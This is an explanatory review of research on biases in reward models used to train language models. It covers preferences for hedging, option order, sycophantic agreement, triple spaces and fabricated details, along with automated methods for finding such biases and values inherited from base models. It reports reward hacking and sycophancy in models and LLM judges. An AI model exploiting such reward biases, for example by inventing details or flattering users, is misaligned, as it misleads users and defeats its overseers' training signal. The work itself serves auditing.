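Some preference for directness is reasonable. If a reward model can identify an answer as correct, needless doubt makes that answer slightly worse. But the preference should weaken when the reward model is likely to be mistaken, and in the leading Skywork model it barely did. That model scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions it got right and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong.

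The researchers used a single stock phrase, and an expert's more natural caveat might lower the score less. In a second test, they attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the highest-scoring label correlated with the reward model's own correctness. Of the five models, the leading Skywork model had the highest correlation, at 0.35, while DeBERTa's was close to zero.

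### Option order and familiar styles

Fein and colleagues tested whether the order of the options in a user's question biases a reward model's scores. They moved the correct option around and checked whether an answer naming it still scored highest. This differs from position bias in an LLM judge, which usually means favouring whichever answer comes first in a comparison. A standard reward model can't have that bias because it scores one answer at a time.

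The order of the options affected every model, with DeBERTa favouring the last option and the newer models the first. The size of the effect varied a lot with the material. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, moving the correct answer between first and last place changed the leading Skywork model's accuracy by 24.3 points on GSM8K questions, by 1.8 points on MMLU and not at all on BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks. People rarely send a chatbot multiple-choice questions, but they do ask it to choose between things they have listed.

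The same study looked for bias toward the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, the researchers calculated how probable each answer was under one language model, compared with the median of nine others. A high value means the answer resembles that model's writing. They did this for ten language models and correlated the values with the rewards.

The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but a few were larger. Answers resembling Qwen2.5-7B's writing scored higher under all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Under the leading Skywork model, answers resembling Llama-2-7B's writing scored lower (−0.21).

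This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because it is a raw correlation with no counterfactual pairs. Qwen2.5-7B came first under all five reward models, including the two built on Llama, and the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of just 0.06 with its own base model's style. The reward models therefore don't seem to favour the style of related models. Qwen2.5-7B may have come first because it is newer than Llama-2-7B and text that resembles its writing is better, or because the developers used some of the same preference data.

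### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided much of the early support for the idea that human feedback encourages sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and then predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature shifted the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. However, both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it.

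Their analysis controls only for the other labelled features, so it shows a correlation and is not a counterfactual test. Newer work has narrowed the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training and argues that most of it arises before preference training.

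Fein and colleagues tested reward models for sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to the question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly an error. The five models still favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. For the leading Skywork model, the rate was 11.7% on PlausibleQA and 51.0% on GSM8K. Editing the reward models' activations reduced the length, hedging and position biases, but it couldn't remove harmful agreement without also losing helpful agreement.

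Bharadwaj and colleagues' results look milder because they define sycophancy differently. Their sycophantic answers validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language, but the user need not be wrong. The four reward models chose these answers less often than people did, so a reward model can avoid favouring flattery and still prefer answers that accept a user's wrong arithmetic. The LLM judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

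A reply's length can also be linked to whether it agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models. Each reply was to a person describing a personal conflict in which other readers had judged that person to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Rewarding short replies might therefore also reward siding with the user, although the length penalty in their own training runs had no significant effect on sycophancy.

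### When is a preference a fault?

Human votes give little reason to call the reward models' preference for lists a fault, since the models and the human majority disagreed on only 12.6% of the structure pairs. After Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models to resist structure, disagreement rose to 17.3%, though the sample is too small to be sure the rise was real. The questions were single English sentences, many of which may suit a list, so the result is only weak evidence about whether people want bullet points in the middle of a long conversation.

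A reward model has to match people's choices on individual questions as well as their overall rate of choosing sycophantic answers. The reward models chose sycophantic answers a little less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those answer pairs.

Fein and colleagues use correctness to judge how a reward model treats length. A reader can reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school maths problem, so a reward model may score it below the concise version, but it shouldn't score the long solution below a wrong answer. This test works only where someone knows the right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing. For such writing, an auditor has little to rely on except readers' preferences.

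Readers' preferences are a poor guide to how a reward model should score agreement and confidence. Sharma and colleagues' annotators sometimes preferred answers that confirmed a mistake. A reward model that predicted their votes perfectly would reward those answers too, and an audit that used the same votes as its standard would find nothing wrong.

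## Can an audit find biases that nobody thought to look for?

Each of the tests for length, jargon and hedging began with a person who suspected that the attribute affected the reward. In 2026, three research groups published methods in which a language model proposes the attributes to test. Many of the biases found this way resemble ones that researchers already knew about. The clearest exception is that the top reward model on RewardBench 2 gives higher scores to text with triple spaces between words.

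### Two numbers that define a bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model favours it and a trusted judge doesn't. An attribute here is any feature that a sentence can describe and that a text either has or lacks. For an attribute A, the researchers build counterfactual pairs and compute A's bias strength, written R(A), along with a second average:

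J(A) = average of the judge's verdicts on the same pairs

A verdict is 1 if the judge prefers the answer with A, 0 if it prefers the other answer and 0.5 if it calls a tie. J(A) is therefore a win rate between 0 and 1. A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, used instead of human annotators because it costs less.

Suppose adding a stock phrase raises the reward by 1.0 point on average, and the judge prefers the version without the phrase in 80 of 100 pairs and the version with it in the other 20. Then R(A) is 1.0, J(A) is 0.20, and the phrase counts as a bias. If the judge rated every pair a tie, J(A) would be 0.5 and the phrase wouldn't count as a bias, however much it raised the reward.

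Both numbers depend on the prompts. In a preliminary test of seven formatting attributes on a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the leading Skywork model gave extra reward only to bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. The researchers therefore wrote 20 narrow topics, such as Python debugging and dream interpretation, used a language model to generate prompts for each, and searched each topic separately for biases.

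### The search loop

For each topic, the method works as follows:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. After grouping similar proposals, 64 candidates remain.
2. GPT-5 mini rewrites answers to 16 or 32 prompts so that they have the candidate attribute, changing as little else as possible.
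3. The reward model scores the original and the rewrite, and the judge compares them. This gives R(A) and J(A).
4. A filter discards the weakest candidates and keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
5. A language model writes four variations on each surviving candidate, and these go back to step 2.

The main runs had five rounds and tested 320 candidates per topic.

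The researchers took two precautions in the first step. They didn't tell the proposing model that the task was to find reward model biases, since it might then have listed biases described in its training data. They also reversed the rewards, so that the highest-scoring answer appeared to have the lowest score. The proposing model therefore looked for faults in the answers that the reward model had scored highest.

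After the last round, the researchers measured the surviving candidates again on new prompts, adding Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriting models. They then read the candidates that passed and removed duplicates and any that people wouldn't find undesirable.

### From a typo to triple spaces

The search found the triple-space bias using prompts for the assistant's opinion on political events or figures. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the proposing model suggested spelling errors as an attribute, which the search then revised three times.

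| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small spelling mistakes or typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | The same word written twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in every gap | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only rewarded attributes would have dropped them. This search could keep them because the judge almost never preferred them, which placed them near the frontier, and because the reward filter removes at most 40% of the candidates. The next revision concerned the gaps between words instead of the words themselves, and it raised the reward.

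Those figures come from small batches. On the final test set, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on the rewriting model, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced answer in about 2% of pairs. Taken literally, a gap of 1.2 points means people would choose the triple-spaced answer 77% of the time.

The effect varies widely by topic. Triple spaces raised the score by 2.37 points when users asked the assistant to affirm a conspiracy theory, and lowered it by 3.68 points in workplace emails. The effect was negative in seven of the 20 topics, including Python debugging and explanations of science. The average across all 20 was only +0.07 points, so even an auditor who suspected triple spaces would have found almost no effect when testing them on an even mixture of these prompts.

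Wang and colleagues observe that the bias is most common in conversational prompts that call for plain text. They don't explain where it comes from, but suggest that researchers who study the network's internals investigate it.

### Which biases held up?

The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a held-out test set, 10 of the 17, from five topics, showed a statistically significant effect on both the reward and the judge. The table lists some of the candidates, with the bias strength under each rewriting model.

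| Attribute | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge win rate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Quotes a named official without a citation | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 0.08–0.18 | Yes |
| Claims to learn continuously from interactions | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.57 | 0.11–0.12 | Yes |
| Suggests a mental health professional to a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | 0.17–0.26 | Yes |
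| Encourages that user to gather evidence | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | 0.11–0.55 | Yes |
| Describes mistakes that get wrongdoers caught | +1.87 | +1.57 | +0.12 | 0.21–0.57 | Yes |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | 0.50 | No |
| Uses long bullets for TikTok ideas | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | 0.18–0.33 | No |

The long-bullet result shows why one rewriting model isn't enough. GPT-5 mini's version gained more than 6 points and Claude Haiku's gained almost none, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the long bullets in GPT-5 mini's rewrites. GPT-5 mini also produced the largest effect of the three rewriting models for 12 of the 17 candidates. This is expected, because the search used only GPT-5 mini until the final checks and so selected attributes that did well in its wording.

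The standard for confirmation is also looser than it looks. It requires a clear effect under two of the three rewriting models, but it tests the reward and the judge separately, so a different pair of models can satisfy each test. This happened with two of the 10 biases: encouragement to gather evidence, and mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. For each, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly met both conditions. When Claude Haiku added encouragement to gather evidence, the reward rose but the judge didn't object, while Grok's rewrites had the opposite result.

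Length may explain some of the other gains. Many of the original answers in the published examples are bare refusals. One five-word refusal to help someone sneak into a concert grew to 29 words after a rewriting model added a mention of the mistakes that get people caught. The instructions said to keep the length about the same, but adding a sentence to a five-word answer makes it several times longer. The reward model may just give curt refusals low scores. Adding triple spaces avoids this problem because it doesn't change the words.

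The most worrying result came from questions about plausible events that never happened. The search found that, on this topic, the reward model favours answers with a short quotation from a named official. In one example, a rewrite added a made-up statement from the developer of the video game Elden Ring to an answer that had said a change to the game couldn't be verified. The researchers suspected a broader preference, so before seeing the test results, they wrote their own attribute, which called for specific and subtly false details about the fictitious event. They also told the rewriting models not to turn refusals into answers or answers into refusals.

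The false details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, about twice as much as the quotation did, and the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. The search had therefore found a narrow case of a wider and stronger bias, but people had to identify the wider bias.

### ARGO: turning a reward model into a written standard

ARGO, the method from Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI, looks for a rubric that makes an LLM judge choose as the reward model does. The judge is a fixed reasoning model, and only the rubric changes. The objective is to find the rubric that minimises

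average of KL( P_RM(y₁ preferred to y₂) ‖ P_judge(y₁ preferred to y₂, given the rubric) )

over many prompts with two answers, y₁ and y₂. KL is the same measure of distance between probabilities that appears in the KL penalty. Suppose the reward model gives y₁ a 73% chance of being the better answer. A rubric that leads the judge to say 60% costs 0.04 on this pair, while one that leads it to say 27% costs 0.46. Because the target is a probability, a rubric loses more for contradicting the reward model where its scores are far apart than where they are nearly equal.

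The search uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Rubrics that agree more closely with the reward model score higher, and each training update makes the language model more likely to write similar ones. Its next prompt also includes feedback on earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, each trained on the preferences of a different group of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies for model behaviour better.

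A top-scoring rubric for Population A ranks relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and steps second, and accuracy fourth. It rates deliverables highly even if they contain "minor inaccuracies". It also lists apparent biases towards accepting the user's premise and confirming the user's view in a confident tone, and against refusing to guess. The rubric for Population B rewards giving the exact answer with few extras. It penalises invented specifics and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

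OpenAI connects the first pattern to the flattery in GPT-4o. But the two groups of people also saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast can't isolate what each group wanted. A cleaner comparison would give the same pairs to both reward models.

ARGO can also show what a reward model neglects. For an OpenAI reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked, ARGO found a rubric that gives the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In one pair with the same content, the reward model preferred the more attractive page even though its buttons were broken. This is unsurprising in a model trained on visual appeal, but it would matter to a developer who used its scores as the only reward for building web pages.

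For Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, against about 64% for rubrics fitted to users' raw votes. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the votes, which makes its preferences easier to describe. The size of the gap depends on what counted as a correct answer, which elsewhere in the study means agreement with the reward model. If it means that here too, the rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices had an advantage, because they were tested on the same kind of labels they were fitted to.

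Even the better figure leaves about a quarter of the reward model's choices unexplained, compared with half for guessing. A rubric can capture the main priorities and still omit a quirk that affects a few percent of answers. ARGO also produces only one rubric per domain, which Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge is too coarse where preferences vary. It would be hard for such a rubric to include a preference like the one for triple spaces, which reverses between a political question and an email.

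### RewardExplainer: explaining one choice at a time

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation briefly describes one behaviour that someone could add to an answer or remove from it, such as restating an equation before solving it.

GPT-4o first writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the small model learns to imitate them. It then generates several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and a counterfactual filter tests them in two ways:

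- ADD: GPT-5.4 mini adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, and the reward should rise.
- REMOVE: GPT-5.4 mini removes it from the higher-scoring answer, and the reward should fall.

The researchers use explanations that pass both tests as positive examples and an equal number that fail at least one as negative examples. They train the small model on these with direct preference optimization, which makes the positive examples more likely relative to the negative ones. The trained explainer can explain a new pair without any rewriting.

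To look for biases, the researchers ran an explainer on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 merged the remaining explanations into six patterns:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical wording
- repeating details from the user's message
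- adding neighbouring topics that the user didn't ask about
- more definite wording, such as "should expect" in place of "can expect"
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

In the last pattern, a precise-looking hedge seems to have raised the reward, whereas Fein and colleagues found that a vague hedge lowers it under newer reward models. A made-up confidence interval could be rewarded as caution without giving the reader any information. The comparison is only suggestive, because the reward models are different.

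The other patterns are mostly familiar, partly because of RewardExplainer's set-up. The prompt for generating explanations lists possible shortcuts, such as unnecessary length, redundancy, "prestige language", confidence and validation. The training data also includes answer pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built to vary length, jargon and the other attributes they studied. RewardExplainer has no fixed list of attributes, but its training pushed it toward biases that people already suspected. Wang and colleagues withheld such hints from their proposing model for this reason.

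He and colleagues also used the patterns to retrain three reward models. They inserted a suspected bias into answers that annotators had rejected, left the chosen answers unchanged, and mixed the new pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control model was trained on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks that test resistance to such biases.

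| Reward model | Benchmark | Before (%) | Ordinary pairs only (%) | With targeted pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
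| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

More than half of each improvement on RewardHackBench also appeared in the control model, so that share came from extra training on ordinary data. The targeted pairs further improved the two older models, especially on JudgeBiasBench, but added less than half a point on either benchmark for the Skywork model, the newest of the three. Scores on JudgeBench, which measures general ability, changed by less than 2 points. The results support targeted retraining for older reward models but give little reason to expect much from it in current ones.

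### Attributes that no sampled answer contains

All three methods start from existing answers, so they can miss a preference for something that none of those answers contains. Wang and colleagues tested their proposing step by planting biases. They chose three attributes that code can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge. When an answer had the planted attribute, they added a bonus to its reward score and subtracted the same amount from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores.

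The proposing model often named the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues infer that the model doesn't only propose attributes that separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. A language model might mention headers and lists whatever the scores were, because they are obvious features of a chatbot's answer. The test therefore suggests that the method would catch common biases, but gives little evidence that it would catch strange ones.

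The share of sampled answers with the attribute mattered more. The proposing model did best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and did worse as the share moved toward 0% or 100%. Each setting had only 10 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Mutation partly makes up for this. None of the sampled answers to the political questions had triple spaces, and the search found that feature only through a typo. Wang and colleagues also compared search plans that each tested 320 candidates. Five rounds of revision seemed to work better than three, and three better than a single large batch of proposals, though they ran each plan only once. A sample without the typo might never have led to triple spaces, and the 13 topics that yielded no candidates may contain biases that a second run would find.

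ARGO and RewardExplainer have no comparable way to go beyond their samples. ARGO's writer can put any criterion in a rubric, but it is rewarded only for criteria that help predict choices between answers in the dataset. RewardExplainer describes differences between two given answers. Neither would be likely to mention triple spaces if every answer in the data had ordinary spacing.

During training, a policy can start to produce text unlike anything the auditor sampled, but it may also never learn to exploit some of the biases the auditor finds. For example, Wang and colleagues caution that a policy might not learn to write with triple spaces, because such text is so unlike what it normally produces.

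### When the judge has the same taste

The search by Wang and colleagues finds disagreements between a reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If both favour the same bad habit, J(A) rises above 0.5 and the habit doesn't count as a bias. The search could realistically miss sycophancy this way, because the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including an earlier Claude model, chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did.

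An audit can also label a preference as a bias when some developers would want it. One confirmed bias is toward suggesting that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. The judge disliked this suggestion in roughly four out of five pairs, perhaps because it can sound condescending to someone who only asked whether Tupac Shakur is alive, but some developers would want their chatbot to make it. Wang and colleagues screened the candidate biases themselves and published examples for readers to check, but they didn't collect votes from independent annotators. Such votes could change the verdict on the milder attributes, though they aren't needed for an obvious flaw such as triple spaces.

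The judge also compares only one pair of responses at a time, so it can't detect when a phrase is repeated across many responses. It rated "Hope this helps!" a tie, so the phrase did not meet the criterion for a bias, even though the reward model consistently gave it a bonus of about 0.9 points. The counselling policy's "Okay" was this kind of habit. To predict such habits, an auditor should also look at attributes with a large R(A) and a J(A) near 0.5, which the criterion excludes.

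ARGO's rubric can omit a preference that the judge and the reward model share. If the judge already favours confident answers without instructions, adding "prefer confident answers" to the rubric will barely improve its agreement with the reward model, so the search may leave that line out. The rubric is best read as a list of the instructions the judge needed to match the reward model, which may not cover everything the reward model rewards.

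Rubrics may also state less of the judge's standard later in training. Population B's early rubrics had explicit caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for invented references, and the next ones used percentage weights. After about 600 steps, the rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria. Accuracy improved, but a reader of the final rubric can no longer see how much a safety problem counts against a fluent answer.

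An auditor can also examine the judge. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar loop for LLM judges, in which a teacher model proposes new biases from a judge's outputs and explanations, which are then confirmed or rejected on a separate test set. This could help an auditor choose a judge whose faults differ from the reward model's.

### An explanation can predict a choice without causing it

If the correct answers in a dataset usually contain numbered steps, the hypothesis that a reward model prefers numbered steps will predict most of its choices, even if the model rewards only correctness. Yet adding numbered steps to a wrong answer might not raise its score.

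He and colleagues measured both properties on 300 new pairs for each reward model. To test prediction, they gave GPT-5 mini an explanation and the two answers, and checked whether the answer that fitted the explanation better was the one with the higher reward. To test causation, they used ADD and REMOVE. These are the results for their smallest explainer, Qwen3-4B:

| Reward model | Predicts the choice (%) | Passes ADD (%) | Passes REMOVE (%) | Passes both (%) |
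|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 91.6 | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 86.8 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 42.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 86.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 41.4 |

Most of the explanations predict the reward model's choice, but more than half fail at least one of the two causal tests. On FsfairX, training raised the share that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o's own explanations. But the tests are lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits raised or lowered the reward at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both.

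Some explanations also pass for the wrong reason. In one of the researchers' examples, the explanation was that the higher-scoring answer invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. The lower-scoring answer ended with an irrelevant question about water on the moon. The rewriting model replaced that question with one about the type of wave, and the reward rose by 2.47 points. Removing the invitation from the higher-scoring answer lowered its reward by only 0.31 points, so much of the rise may have come from deleting the irrelevant question.

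ARGO's rubrics have had no such test. Sodhi and colleagues measure only how well a rubric reproduces the reward model's choices, and they say it is unclear whether editing a criterion would change a trained policy in the intended way. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* gives a reason for caution, since it reports that training a rubric writer with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the resulting preferences but lowered the fidelity of the rubrics. However, its rubrics are used to grade answers, not to explain a reward model.

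An auditor could combine the methods by taking each criterion from an ARGO rubric, building counterfactual pairs for it with several rewriting models, and measuring its bias strength topic by topic. If, for example, accepting the user's premise raised the reward even when the premise was false, that would be much better evidence of a fault than the rubric criterion alone.

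## What values do reward models express, and where do they come from?

If an auditor keeps answers short enough, a reward model can score every possible answer rather than a sample. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model builds text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers had a reward model score each token as the whole answer, then read the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

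They tested ten reward models from the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard. Four are built on Gemma 2 (three with 27 billion parameters and one with 2 billion), and six on versions of Llama 3 with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

The clearest contrast is between two reward models from one developer. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love" in various spellings, "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest largely to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness shaped the Gemma-based model's rankings and training for helpfulness shaped the Llama-based model's. That explanation is hard to accept because they later reported that both models had the same preference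 data.

The researchers used EloEverything as an outside standard for measuring disagreement. Visitors to this website choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher, and it had about 7,500 topics and 1.8 million comparisons. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs of topics in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.55). A reward model and the website's users agreed on only about 65% of pairs (a correlation of 0.29). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but the top topic was "Sports bra" for one model and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

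The website's users aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures, so the gap between people and models is hard to interpret. The disagreement between models is more informative. Nine of the ten were in the leaderboard's top twenty, so models with similar benchmark results had quite different preferences.

### "Best" is not the reverse of "worst"

Asking for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest" barely changed the rankings. Asking for the "worst" thing didn't reverse them. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

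The researchers compared the scores with published lists that rate how positive or negative words are. When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models separated mildly positive words from strongly positive ones more sharply than they separated mildly negative words from strongly negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the models separated negative words more sharply on average, but only five did so individually. Developers usually ask annotators which answer is better, and Christian and colleagues think this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers from terrible ones. They didn't test this by training a reward model on judgments of which answer is worse.

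### Words for groups of people

Several words for minority groups ranked near the bottom of the lists for the "greatest thing", including "Blacks" in the Gemma-based model from the pair above and "homosexuals" in the Llama-based one. Neither word is a sensible answer to the question, so a low score doesn't prove prejudice by itself. The comparison with EloEverything is stronger evidence, because its users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

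A search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens also turned up the word "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. Any developer would want a low score for that answer to the "worst" question, but low scores on both suggest that the reward model penalises the word itself, whatever the answer asserts. A policy trained on such scores might avoid mentioning a group even where the subject calls for it.

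Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety datasets. This is hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.

### What one token can show

The one-word test scores every token, so it will find any that score highly on their own. But annotators compare full answers, so a reward model's training data contains almost nothing like a lone token. A word's score alone may also be a poor guide to how it affects the score of a paragraph.

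A little formatting can matter as much as the choice of word. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6, while "LOVE" between two bold markers scored 9.0. The longer answer came from a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For answers of around 20 tokens, the same search produced ungrammatical strings, and the highest-scoring one praised "authentic Love" and ended "Cheers friend!"

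The longer searches repeated some of the one-word results, such as high scores for love and low scores for code. But they covered only one reward model and a few questions, and the researchers didn't formally test the effects of wording on longer answers. An auditor therefore can't infer from a high score for "freedom" how the model would score two essays on gun control.

### Gemma's love and Llama's freedom

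Base model alone explained about 27% of the variation in how differently the ten models ranked tokens. Leaderboard position predicted these differences much better, and base model added little to a prediction that already included position. The two are hard to separate in this sample because the large Gemma-based models held three of the top five places, while the Llama-based models all ranked between 10th and 20th.

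In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the base model's influence more directly, using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated to measure values in text. One list, the Big Two, contains words for *agency*, or pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, or forming relationships ("friends", "family"). The researchers gave the ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

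When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when it asked for the worst thing. The effects were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

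A second list covers five moral concerns. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the difference in care clearly reversed. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have little to do with approval.

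The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, from which such reward models are trained, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion nouns. So did the earlier pretrained versions, which had learned only to continue text.

### Turning two language models into a reward

The difference between two language models can itself be written as a reward. If training maximises average reward minus β times the KL penalty, the ideal result is

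π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₁(y|x) is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π₂(y|x) is the trained model's, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives the *implicit reward*:

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + c(x)

The constant c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. The formula works even if nobody trained the second model from the first. In that case, it describes a hypothetical reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

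Rare tokens cause trouble, because a tiny probability can grow ten-thousandfold and remain tiny. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This invented example sets β to 1 and c(x) to 0:

| Answer | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 | Implicit reward | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 | +0.47 |
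| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | +9.21 | 0.00 |

Without the weighting, the code fragment would look like the main difference between the models. The weighted score better describes how the models differ, but it is no longer the reward that would produce model 2.

To check the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "duty", and the score recovered those words. They then compared seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap generally grew with model size.

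### How much preference data does it take?

The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, and another used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

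Training on the Skywork preference data narrowed the gap between the two models early on, but it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through, before it had closed. The models moved closer as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families".

Substantially shrinking the inherited difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. The number of pairs mattered more than their source. By this measure, the 77,000 Skywork pairs used to train many published reward models weren't quite enough.

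This figure doesn't apply to all reward models. One that the researchers built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from other developers, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

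The researchers also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. Training all the weights might remove an inherited preference with less data.

### Whose opinions, and whose English?

Reward models also differ in how closely they match particular groups of people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with survey answers from 60 American demographic groups. For each of 493 questions, Elle scored every answer option, converted the scores into percentages and measured how far these were from each group's answers.

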